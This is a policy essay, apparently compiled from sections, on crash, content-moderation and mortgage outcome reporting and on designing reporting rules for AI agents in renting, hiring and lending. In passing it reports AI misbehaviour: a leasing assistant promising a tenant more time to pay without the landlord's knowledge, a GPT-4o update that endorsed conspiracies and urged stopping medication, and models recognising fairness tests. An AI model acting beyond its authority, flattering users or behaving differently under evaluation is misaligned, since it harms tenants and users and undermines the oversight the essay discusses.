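The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, avoids the problem of coverage by naming the companies that must report. Its 2021 standing general order applies to makers and operators of self-driving vehicles, and to makers of cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a human supervises. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says the agency wants timely notice of real crashes so it can respond to safety concerns.

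A company must report a crash if an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough, for example if someone died or went to hospital, or a pedestrian was hit. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* describes these conditions. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched off just before impact.

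NHTSA relaxed the order, effective June 16, 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed a tow, or a self-driving crash that caused only minor damage. The agency's chief counsel said the change would let manufacturers "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The change also makes trends harder to interpret. If a company reported 30 driver-assistance crashes a year under the old rules, ten of them only because a vehicle needed a tow, its total would fall to 20 even if its cars were no safer.

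In 2024, Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports under the order. One of its cars had struck a pedestrian in San Francisco the year before, and Cruise's reports left out that the car then dragged her along the road. A penalty like this gives companies a reason to report accurately, but the agency can catch an omission only if it has other evidence about the crash.

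A report of a single crash can be enough to start an investigation. Comparing companies is harder because the order doesn't require them to report how far their vehicles drove, much as if mortgage lenders reported their denials but not their applications. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes and its cars drove 20 million miles, while another reports ten crashes and its cars drove one million miles. The second company reports fewer crashes, but its rate is ten per million miles, five times the first company's rate of two.

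Even with mileage data, a fair comparison would need to account for where the cars drove and how companies learn about crashes. A mile on a motorway carries different risks from a mile in a city centre. A robotaxi operator usually knows about every collision, however minor, while a carmaker whose vehicles don't send back data may depend on customers to report them. The company with better monitoring then appears more dangerous. Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem, because people often don't report minor collisions to the police.

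By mid-2026 the reporting rule was still an order, not a permanent regulation. NHTSA proposed to extend and modify it, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's safety work. According to the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA plans a separate rule on how to assess self-driving vehicles, including measures "to predict and to track safety outcomes". Those measures could supply the missing rates if they include distance driven.

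### Removals without the posts left up

The EU's Digital Services Act produces far more records. When an online platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons and send the statement to the European Commission's public database. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) lists what a statement must contain, including the kind of restriction, whether the platform used automated systems, and whether the content was illegal or just against the platform's terms.

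Platforms had previously published only totals, often covering six months or more, so outsiders could hardly study individual decisions. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database "revolutionary" for this reason. Eight social media platforms submitted 353 million statements in the database's first 100 days in 2023, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023). That is about 3.5 million a day, so these platforms filed as many records in a few days as US mortgage lenders file in a year.

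Despite their volume, the records weren't informative. All eight platforms met the legal requirements, but most left out important details that were optional. They could also choose broad categories when giving reasons for a restriction. One of the most common reasons was that the content fell outside the "scope of the platform service", which could describe almost anything a platform doesn't want. Researchers can't use a label like that to find out how often platforms remove political speech, for example.

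*The DSA Transparency Database* also compared the statements with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, especially for X. In its statements, X reported making every decision without automation, which is hard to believe for a platform of its size. The platforms differed greatly in how fast they acted and what they restricted, but part of the difference came from how they filled in the form. An analyst who took the records at face value could therefore wrongly conclude that the platforms' policies differed.

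The form is partly at fault. For instance, platforms have to explain account suspensions, but the form gave them no way to state that a decision applied to an account rather than a single post.

The database also records only restrictions, so it leaves out posts that the platform reviewed and left up. It doesn't include the text of removed posts either. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts in Polish and 5,000 in German. It might be stricter with German speakers, or they might post more. Even an analyst who knew the number of posts in each language would need to see some of the posts to judge whether the removals were justified.

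### Comparison with mortgage reporting

| | Mortgage reports | New York hiring audits | US crash order | EU content database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Lenders above set thresholds | Employers that consider their tool covered | Companies that NHTSA names | Online platforms, except small ones |
| Unit of record | One application or loan | Totals for each group, often pooled across jobs or employers | One crash | One restriction |
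| Is the total number of decisions known? | Applications yes, enquiries no | Often for the audited tool, not for all employers | No, and neither is mileage | No, only restrictions |
| Is group membership recorded? | Race, ethnicity and sex, with gaps | Race and sex, often with large gaps | No | No |
| Who checks accuracy | Examiners, against a sample of loan files | An auditor the employer hires; the city checks a few | NHTSA, which can penalise false or incomplete reports | Independent auditors at the largest platforms; outside researchers |
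| What follows a bad result | Possible examination and referral to the Justice Department | Nothing automatic | Possible investigation or recall | Nothing automatic |

Only the mortgage reports contain individual records of both favourable and unfavourable decisions, so only they let an analyst compare a rejected person with a similar person who was accepted. New York's audits count both kinds of decision, but an analyst can't break down the totals by job or qualifications.

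Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Robotaxi operators already know how far their cars drive, so they could report monthly mileage for each city. Large platforms could report how many posts they host in each language. New York's problem is harder to fix by adding a field, because an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't file anything. The city would have to base coverage on something it can verify, such as whether the software scores applicants at all, and employers that barely look at the scores would then object.

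## Where does outcome reporting fail when AI agents make the decisions?

Whether New York's hiring law applies depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score. That test is less useful when an AI agent handles everything from an applicant's first enquiry to the final answer. Reports on such agents would have several of the weaknesses of mortgage data, often in a worse form, and add new ones.

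### Where AI already decides

Renters increasingly meet an AI system first. Spencer Fane's *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026), a law firm's note, describes chatbots that answer questions about availability, prices and screening criteria before any member of staff gets involved. Bisaha (2026) reported for NPR, in *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*, that landlords also use chatbots to deal with existing tenants. SmarterArticles' *Rental Chatbots Get It Wrong* (2026), a blog post that draws on a local newspaper, gives two examples: Eva, an agent that greets prospective tenants for the property company Essex Property Trust, and an assistant on the listings site Zumper that answers questions and helps to book tours.

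In hiring and credit, AI more often scores or ranks people. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). The share of mortgage lenders using AI rose to 38% in 2024, and 63% of those lenders relied on outside companies' systems for work such as underwriting and risk scoring (figures cited in Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, *Hidden in the Reasons*, 2026). Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae introduced rules in 2026 on how lenders must oversee their AI, according to a lawyer's article in National Mortgage Professional (*Governing AI In The Post–Reg B World*, 2026). There is less evidence for insurance, but NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* includes property insurers in its account of AI's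 spread through housing.

A person often still makes the final decision, at least formally, but Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that staff may come to approve whatever the system suggests.

### Refusals that leave no record

A lender reports which of a few possible outcomes each mortgage application had. An AI agent that handles enquiries about flats may never refuse anyone, but it can suggest a more expensive flat, offer a tour next week instead of tomorrow, ask for another document, or stop replying. If the renter gives up, the landlord has no denial to report.

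*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is a test of AI decisions that records more than approvals and denials. It records which of five price levels the model offers a borrower, because a borrower who gets the worst price still counts as approved. It also records whether the model asks for more information before deciding.

Small differences can also add up over a long exchange. Suppose an enquiry has five steps between the first message and a signed lease, and at each step the agent keeps 95% of white renters and 93% of Black renters. By the end, 77% of white renters and 70% of Black renters remain. With 1,000 enquirers in each group, this final gap is about four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the gap at any single step is less than two standard errors, and a regulator with data on only one step would probably dismiss it.

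Even simple software can cause this kind of loss. NFHA (2026) and two other groups investigated Tenant Turner, a rental platform, and found that it let landlords limit online tour booking for people who pay with housing vouchers, which are government help with rent. Tenant Turner replied that these renters could still contact landlords directly. Renters book tours before they apply for a flat, so application records would not have shown a problem.

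Mortgage data also miss people whom loan officers discourage from applying, but they include anyone who submits a formal application. Many dealings with AI agents have no similar step that would bring people into the data.

### Several companies, one decision

Laura Mack, a tenant in North Carolina, owed $4,000 in rent and had an email from the leasing office agreeing that she could pay on November 30. The landlord evicted her anyway. According to *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman* (Landymore, 2026), the landlord says its AI assistant wrote the email without the landlord's knowledge. Mack has asked a court to reverse the eviction.

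The company that trained the model, the company that built it into a leasing assistant, and the landlord that used it may all have contributed to an email like that. Reed and colleagues point out that each knows something the others don't. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the business using the agent knows the setting but may never hear about the weaknesses. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's financial regulator, warns that regulators may struggle to identify who is responsible for an AI's decision.

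Deciding who should file a report is fairly easy. The landlord can do it because it knows who asked for more time and what happened to them. Mortgage lenders already report decisions that rely partly on Fannie Mae's software. Explaining a gap to a regulator is harder for the landlord, which may know only that it pays for a leasing service, than for a mortgage lender, which can at least describe its own overlays and exceptions.

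Comparing deployers would help identify the cause of a gap. If only one landlord out of 500 has a gap, its own instructions to the agent are a likely cause, but a gap at all 500 suggests a problem with the model or the product. A regulator could make that comparison only if the reports showed which landlords used the same product. Sometimes no single component is at fault. Morla and colleagues cite a simulation by Madigan and co-authors in which several agents scored borrowers together and produced a bias that the researchers couldn't trace to any one agent.

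### Too few people between updates

A deployer can change an agent's model or instructions in an afternoon, and the new version may treat people differently. It takes much longer to collect enough decisions to tell whether it does.

Suppose an agent denies 10% of applicants and an update raises that to 12%. The number of people a regulator needs under each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

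p₁ and p₂ are the two denial rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real change, at 80%. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1956 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,800 people before the update and 3,800 after it. Comparing two racial groups under one version would likewise take about 3,800 people in each group.

| Denial rates compared | People needed in each group | Time needed at 100 people a week per group |
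|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 | Nearly 3 years |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 9 months |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 7 weeks |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 2 weeks |

A deployer that updates its agent every month and sees 100 people a week from each group would miss most changes smaller than about six percentage points. Detecting whether an update widened a racial gap takes even more data. If the denial rate was 10% for both Black and white applicants, and an update raised only the Black rate to 12%, a regulator would need data on about 7,400 applicants from each group before the update and another 7,400 from each after it.

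Pooling outcomes across model versions gives a larger sample but can hide bias in each version. Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models the same 24,024 pairs of job applicants, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected applicants with white names for callbacks 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points (Llama-3.1-8B). An employer that switched from GPT-3.5-turbo to Llama-3.1-8B halfway through a year would have had an average gap of less than half a point, despite favouring white names in the first half and Black names in the second.

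An agent's behaviour can also drift between updates as it accumulates information from earlier interactions, so National Mortgage Professional recommends testing agents more than once a year. That is sensible for tests the lender runs itself, but checking real outcomes more often leaves fewer people in each sample. Small mortgage lenders already have too few applicants in a year for a reliable comparison, and large deployers of agents could have the same problem over shorter periods.

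### Rare and serious failures

Even with plenty of data, an average can look good while an agent occasionally does something terrible. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with 87% average accuracy that handles routine tasks well but fails unpredictably on the complex cases where mistakes do the most harm. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops monitoring methods, so they have an interest in the argument, but the arithmetic supports it.

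Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in every 10,000 conversations. A deployer with 5,000 conversations a year has about a 61% chance of seeing no such mistake that year, so a clean record is weak evidence that the agent doesn't make them. Twenty deployers of that size could expect about ten in their combined 100,000 conversations, too few to noticeably change the overall rate of complaints or refusals.

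The record may also misclassify a disaster. A log of requests for more time to pay would list Mack's request as granted, and a log of evictions would show a tenant who owed rent. Someone would have to link the two records to see what had gone wrong.

The possible outcomes of a mortgage application are few enough to list on a form, even though a wrongful denial can do serious harm. AI agents can do things that nobody thought to list. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude ordered live fish when it ran the vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*.

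### The same rejection everywhere

Separate reports from each deployer also can't show how one person fares across all deployers. Suppose three employers each reject 40 of the same 100 applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, all three will reject about six people (40% × 40% × 40%). If the employers use one model in the same way, they will all reject the same 40. Each employer reports a 40% rejection rate in both cases.

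Bommasani and colleagues found a milder version of this in the records of pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants using online games. Among people who applied for four jobs through pymetrics, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the software had rejected applicants for each job independently, at the average rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were not recommended for any, also more than the researchers expected by chance. Most jobs used different models, but pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so similar models tended to produce the same recommendation. Employers could overrule the software, but the researchers think they rarely considered people it had rejected.

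The researchers also scored 939 applicants with 495 of the company's models, and every applicant would have passed at least 52 models. But in a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, applicants needed about 25 applications to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Language models may have the same effect. In a simulation of hiring in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the share of applicants whom every firm screened out was highest when all the firms used the same model. The share was only slightly higher when firms chose different models from one company than when they chose models at random.

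Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared models exclude more people overall. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether employers use one model or 90. When employers share a model, the runner-up for the first job becomes the top candidate for the second. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from a single model.

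Their argument works for jobs and flats, where the number available is roughly fixed. It is weaker for credit, because a lender can refuse everyone below a certain score without lending to anyone else instead, so a shared model can reduce the number of people who get a loan at all. Even when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model may change who is left out, and a regulator may care who those people are.

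Mortgage lending carries some of this risk because most lenders use one of a few underwriting systems. Their underwriters can overrule the software, however. HMDA reports don't name applicants, so they aren't designed to show when several lenders turn down the same person.

### Applicants with their own agents

Applicants use AI too. SmarterArticles describes a renter who asked ChatGPT and Claude for a shortlist of homes that matched his price and location, though he eventually found a flat by word of mouth. One renter is weak evidence of a trend, but if the practice spreads, it will change who applies and therefore what the denial rates mean.

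Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black renters are interested in a landlord's flats, and 700 in each group meet the landlord's requirements. If everyone applies, the landlord denies 30% of each group. Now suppose half of the unqualified white renters don't apply because their agents read the requirements and advise them not to. The landlord applies the same requirements as before but now denies 150 of 850 white applicants, or about 18%, and still denies 30% of Black applicants, a gap of about 12 percentage points.

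Agents that apply widely would increase the number of reported denials. If a renter's agent sends 50 applications and 49 fail, the landlords' reports would contain 49 denials of one person. Mortgage brokers already influence who applies where, but a broker can't submit hundreds of applications overnight at almost no cost.

### Complete logs and missing factors

Omitted variables could be less of a problem with agents than with loan officers. A loan officer's impression of an applicant never enters the data, so Bhutta and colleagues had to use underwriting software as indirect evidence of unrecorded risk. An agent works from its instructions, the application, any documents it retrieves and the earlier messages, and a deployer can save all of these. If the deployer does, the log contains any factor that influenced the agent's decision, and the omitted-variable error can shrink towards zero.

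This works only if the log is complete. If the agent consults another company's background check and the deployer saves only the final score, the log lacks the reasons behind that score. If a manager can overrule the agent, the manager's impressions are missing too. An analyst who receives only a short report based on the log, with income and credit score but not the messages, is no better off than one who uses HMDA data.

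But a complete log makes included-variable bias a bigger problem. A renter's message might mention a church, a college, a former address or a relative's name, and any of these can stand in for race, as can the writing style. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical study, reviews research in which models inferred people's demographic group from the prose of résumés without identifying details, and made racist decisions based on dialect alone. An analyst who controls for the whole text would compare people who are alike in all these respects, and would hide any discrimination that worked through them.

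Controlling for text that reveals race also makes the estimate less precise, because few people have similar texts but different races. If the text predicts 95% of the variation in race, a regression needs about 20 times as many people for the same precision, unless the text also makes the decisions much easier to predict. A regulator and a mortgage lender also couldn't argue about every phrase in thousands of conversations the way they can about each of a dozen controls.

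### Language models as mortgage lenders

In a controlled experiment, researchers don't have to choose which variables to control for, because they give a model the same application twice and change only the detail that indicates the applicant's race.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in lending, described in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They took 1,000 real applications from the 2022 HMDA data and made six versions of each, with the applicant either Black or white and a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In further tests, they replaced the stated race with a typically Black or white name, or with the city in the applicant's state that had the largest or smallest share of Black residents. The results below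 are from the 2025 version of the paper.

| Sign of race | Approval of Black applicants, compared with white | Interest rate, compared with white |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City | No significant difference | 0.06 points higher |

In tests by Bowen and colleagues, stating on an application that the applicant was Black reduced the chance of approval as much as lowering the credit score by about 120 points. The gap was widest for applicants with weak credit. Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates by about 60%. All eight models tested suggested higher rates for Black applicants.

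The effect of names is more relevant to real lending, since lenders would be unlikely to tell a model the applicant's race. It would also be hard to find in outcome data, because at a denial rate of 8%, a lender would need about 7,300 applicants in each group to detect a gap of 1.3 percentage points.

Tests in 2026 found that names had little or no effect on lending decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3 model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications with typically Black or white names, and it approved both groups at the same rate. They repeated their main tests on two other open models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, consumer credit and medical triage. None of their 36 comparisons between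 racial groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Morla and colleagues found only a few small effects in four models, and the effects in hiring disadvantaged white men.

This is encouraging, but the tests are narrow. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic credit files and couldn't rule out a small penalty when models ranked borrowers. The models also usually identified an obvious test. When applications were identical except for the name, the models ranked them equally every time, and 89% of their answers about the task's purpose described it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality to learn anything from the rankings. Morla and colleagues set out to study agents, but each decision came from a single request to a model, so they didn't test what happens over a long exchange.

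The result was very different when the sign of race was the applicant's neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They then changed the location on each application to a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The models saw the percentage of minority residents but not the applicant's race. Three of the four models denied the original applications more often than the relocated ones. The largest gap was in Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the relocated ones.

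These were small models from 2024, and the test probably exaggerates the danger. A lender has no good reason to tell a model how many minority residents a neighbourhood has. The applications also lacked credit scores, so the models had little other information to use. But instructions to be fair were less reliable here than in the experiment by Bowen and colleagues. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, while telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1.

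Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names in hiring, showed no bias by name in mortgage lending, and penalised minority neighbourhoods heavily. A regulator can't assume that a model that passes a name-based test will treat real applicants equally, because their applications contain many other signs of race.

Equal denial rates can also hide unequal treatment. A fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied original and relocated applications at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. Among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it denied in both versions, it listed "Other" as a reason for 51% of the originals and 8% of the relocated ones. Applicants can't correct or dispute "Other" as they could a specific reason, such as having too much debt.

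## What would a reporting rule for AI agents have to require?

Lawmakers would have to require more than denial rates, which would not show the difference in the reasons that Mistral-7B gave, but less than full records, which would include millions of private conversations that regulators have no time to read. The options in between are easiest to compare for one kind of deployer, such as landlords who use agents to deal with prospective tenants.

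### Which decisions, and whose report

Lawmakers could define the rule's scope by technology, by how much weight the deployer gives the software, or by the kind of decision. A definition of "AI agent" would soon be out of date, and companies could redesign products to avoid it. New York's hiring law is based on the software's weight in the decision, which lets employers decide for themselves that they are exempt. The kind of decision is easier to verify. If every landlord with more than, say, 200 flats had to report all its rental applications, a regulator could use property records to check who was covered. A field in each application's record would state what part, if any, an agent played. The reports would also include decisions that people made alone, which the regulator could compare with the agents' decisions. But landlords who use no AI would have to report too.

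The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties to listed "high-risk" uses, including some in employment, education and essential services. Whether these duties cover a system depends largely on the use its maker intended. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent's risks can grow when someone gives it a new tool or setting, even if its intended use stays the same.

A threshold of 200 flats would exempt small landlords, even though thousands of them may use the same product. The law could instead count a product's decisions across all its customers and require the vendor to file reports for the small landlords.

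Larger landlords could file their own reports, since they know what happened to each applicant, but they may not know which model the agent was running. Reed and colleagues argue that the regulated business should remain primarily responsible, but that regulation should recognise how the companies behind the product shape its risks. A reporting rule could do this by making the landlord responsible for the report and requiring the vendor to supply the product details. It could also require the developer to give each version of its model a fixed name and tell customers when the model changes.

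Developers don't always announce changes to their models clearly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI quietly updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. Users complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. If a landlord's AI leasing agent ran on a model like that, the landlord would need to know which applicants the agent had dealt with that week.

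Agents also rely on outside services, such as background checks. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the suppliers of such services often fall outside the AI Act's main categories, so the Act leaves their cooperation mostly to contracts. A reporting rule could at least require the deployer to name any outside service that contributed to a decision.

### When a record begins

Starting the record at the formal application, as mortgage reporting does, keeps it short and limits it to people whose finances are known. But it leaves out everyone the agent discouraged from applying. Starting at first contact would include them, but it would also add repeat enquiries from the same person, enquiries from people who were only curious, and enquiries made by other people's software.

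As a compromise, the rule could require a short record when someone gives contact details and asks about a particular flat, and a full record when that person applies. The short record could hold the date, the agent's version, how long the agent took to reply and the last step the person reached. A landlord with 5,000 enquiries and 1,000 applications would file 5,000 short records, which software can produce automatically, and 1,000 full ones. Even without knowing anyone's race, the regulator could see whether a smaller share of enquirers got tours after an update.

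### A model record

A full record for one rejected applicant might look like this:

| Field | Example | What a regulator could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Landlord 417 | Comparing landlords |
| Model and version | Leasing product 5.2, running a named model released on March 3 | Comparing products, and the same product before and after an update |
| Instructions in force | Code 8C41, in use since March 10 | Seeing whether the landlord changed the agent's instructions |
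| Agent's role | Answered the enquiry, requested documents, recommended denial | Separating the agent's decisions from people's |
| Human override | None; reviewer 12 approved the recommendation | Checking whether reviewers overrule the agent more often for one group |
| Factors relied on | Income 2.8 times the rent, credit score 640, one late payment, outside background check | Comparing similar applicants |
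| Outcome | Denied two days after applying | Measuring gaps in denials and delays |
| Reason given | Income below three times the rent | Checking the reason against the recorded income |
| Later result | None; for tenants, whether they paid their rent on time in the first year | Testing whether the landlord's criteria predict anything |

The instructions appear only as a code, which software calculates from their text, so the code changes whenever the text does. The landlord keeps the text and must produce it if the regulator asks.

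"Factors relied on" is the hardest field to fill in honestly. A deployer can list what the agent received but can't observe which parts of it mattered. Asking the agent doesn't solve this, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation that, as Reed and colleagues warn, need not be true. The field should therefore list all the relevant facts the agent had, with their values. The agent's stated reason is still worth recording, because the applicant may act on it and the regulator can check it. For example, if the agent cites low income but the record shows an income of 3.4 times the rent, the regulator can see that something is wrong without knowing the agent's real reason.

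The override field also needs more than a yes or no. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP advises companies that an organisation chart doesn't prove human oversight. They need to show who reviewed the system's decisions, what authority that person had and what would make them step in. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what, which ordinary logs, typically of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, don't capture. For a reporting rule, the essential facts are what the agent recommended, what the landlord finally decided and who made any change. With these, a regulator could spot a reviewer who approved 2,000 recommendations without changing any, and so probably wasn't reviewing them.

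The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for managing agents, including a traceable identity for each agent and the ability to audit it. It cautions that the practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity.

### Why the version matters

Suppose 50 landlords use the same screening agent. Each has 100 white and 100 Black applicants, and denies 20% of the white applicants and 26% of the Black applicants. Another 450 landlords in the same region don't use the agent. Each has the same number of applicants from each group and denies 20% of each.

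| Records compared | Applicants in each group | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One landlord that uses the agent | 100 | 6 | 1.0 |
| All 50 landlords that use the agent | 5,000 | 6 | 7.1 |
| All 500 landlords | 50,000 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Without a product name in the record, the regulator can test landlords one at a time or all together. If it tests them separately and flags any gap of about two standard errors or more, chance will put roughly nine of the 50 above that threshold, and the regulator might blame those nine for a problem that all 50 share. If it tests all 500 together, it finds a gap of 0.6 points, which looks too small to worry about. It has to group the landlords by product to find the 6-point gap that chance can't explain.

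The version number helps find the cause of a gap in denial rates. Suppose the vendor updated the agent halfway through the year. The old version denied 20% of both white and Black applicants, and the new one denies 20% of white applicants and 32% of Black applicants. With 2,500 applicants in each group under each version, the gap grows from zero to 12 percentage points, or nearly ten standard errors. The vendor could restore the old version while it looks for the fault.

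Pooling reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct omitted-variable bias, such as a gap that comes from unrecorded savings. The comparison between versions is less prone to this bias, because applicants' savings are unlikely to change on the day of an update. It is stronger still if the vendor updates the agent for 25 landlords first, because the other 25 show what would have happened without the update. The instructions field records any rule that the landlords introduced on the same day, so that analysts don't attribute the rule's effects to the new version.

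### Learning applicants' race without telling the agent

The regulator needs to know which group each applicant belongs to in order to calculate any of these gaps. Deployers could ask applicants, as mortgage lenders do, or the regulator could estimate race from names and addresses. Asking is better if most people answer, because estimates can introduce errors.

If deployers ask, they shouldn't do it through the agent, because the answer would become part of the conversation the agent uses to make its recommendation. A separate form could send the answer to a database that neither the agent nor the staff who review its decisions can open. The small-business lending rule requires a similar separation where feasible.

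European law makes this harder. A new provision of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*) lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't work. Companies can't share the sensitive data with anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The European Commission had wanted a looser test of necessity, but legislators restored the strict one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

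The provision allows deployers to check for bias but doesn't require it. The ban on passing the data to others also appears to rule out a European version of HMDA on this legal basis, since HMDA has lenders send each applicant's race to the government. A European reporting rule would need its own legal authority, or deployers could calculate the gaps themselves and report only totals. A regulator with only the totals couldn't recalculate the gaps using different controls.

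### Checking, publishing and flagging

Regulators could leave accuracy to the deployer, require an audit by a firm that the deployer pays, or do their own checks by comparing a sample of reports with the agent's logs. The last option needn't be expensive, because if 5% of a landlord's records are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false record.

A sample of reported cases can't reveal cases that the landlord left out. The regulator could find those by starting from the logs and looking for the matching reports. It could also send its own test enquiries and check whether they appear in the next filing.

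Both checks depend on the logs still being available. The AI Act's *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for annual reporting. If a company filed its 2028 report on March 1, 2029, it might already have deleted the logs from January to August. A reporting rule should require deployers to keep logs until the regulator has had time to check them, perhaps for two years.

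Publishing every record, as with mortgages, would let journalists and tenants' groups do their own analysis. But neighbours know who moved into a flat and when, so they could easily identify a successful applicant. Publishing totals for each landlord, product and version would be safer, and approved researchers could use the individual records under supervision. Even totals can expose people, so the regulator would have to withhold those based on very few people. For example, if only one Black applicant applied to a building in March, the building's denial rate for Black applicants that month would reveal the outcome.

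Public totals would also help landlords choose between products, provided the regulator published both the raw gap and the gap that remains after holding other factors equal, and listed those factors.

A regulator should consider both the size of a gap and its statistical certainty when deciding whom to examine. With 500,000 applicants in each group, a gap of 0.3 percentage points could be nearly four standard errors wide, but the regulator may have more urgent cases. It could set a minimum gap, such as 2 percentage points after accounting for applicants' finances, and look sooner at any gap that widens after an update. It would examine the vendor if all of a product's customers had a gap, and the landlord if only one did. Missing records, missing answers about race and a high share of vague reasons should also be grounds for an examination, since a landlord with poor records could otherwise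 escape attention. A flag should do no more than start an examination, as in mortgage lending.

### What the EU AI Act would catch

The AI Act already contains monitoring duties, but they haven't taken effect. The Digital Omnibus amendments, now in force according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

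Under the EU AI Act, the main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027.

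Article 72 doesn't mention comparing outcomes between groups. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A hiring agent that finds productive staff could perform well under that definition while rejecting women more often than equally able men. Providers must examine their training data for bias, so a careful provider may look at outcomes by sex or race, but Article 72 doesn't require the provider to send the results to a regulator.

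Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so they can include discrimination. But an employer with a gap of one standard error, like each of the 50 landlords, has no reason to think that such a breach has occurred. The provider can see the pattern more easily because it can gather data from all 50 customers, but nobody has told it to make the comparison.

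Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on people's rights before they start using it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty doesn't cover some systems, including those used to manage staff. They add that the assessment is done once or periodically, while an agent's behaviour may change regularly.

The Act is therefore likely to catch faults that a provider or deployer notices, and it will give investigators logs and documents, but it would probably miss a gap that appears only in pooled results.

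### Watching continuously

Gardhouse and colleagues propose that regulators rely less on one-off reports and more on "ongoing visibility" into how agents behave in practice. A report that is accurate when a company files it can soon be out of date. With continuous access, a regulator could learn within days that an updated agent had stopped replying to people or started promising tenants more time to pay. An annual report might arrive a year too late and have no field for either problem.

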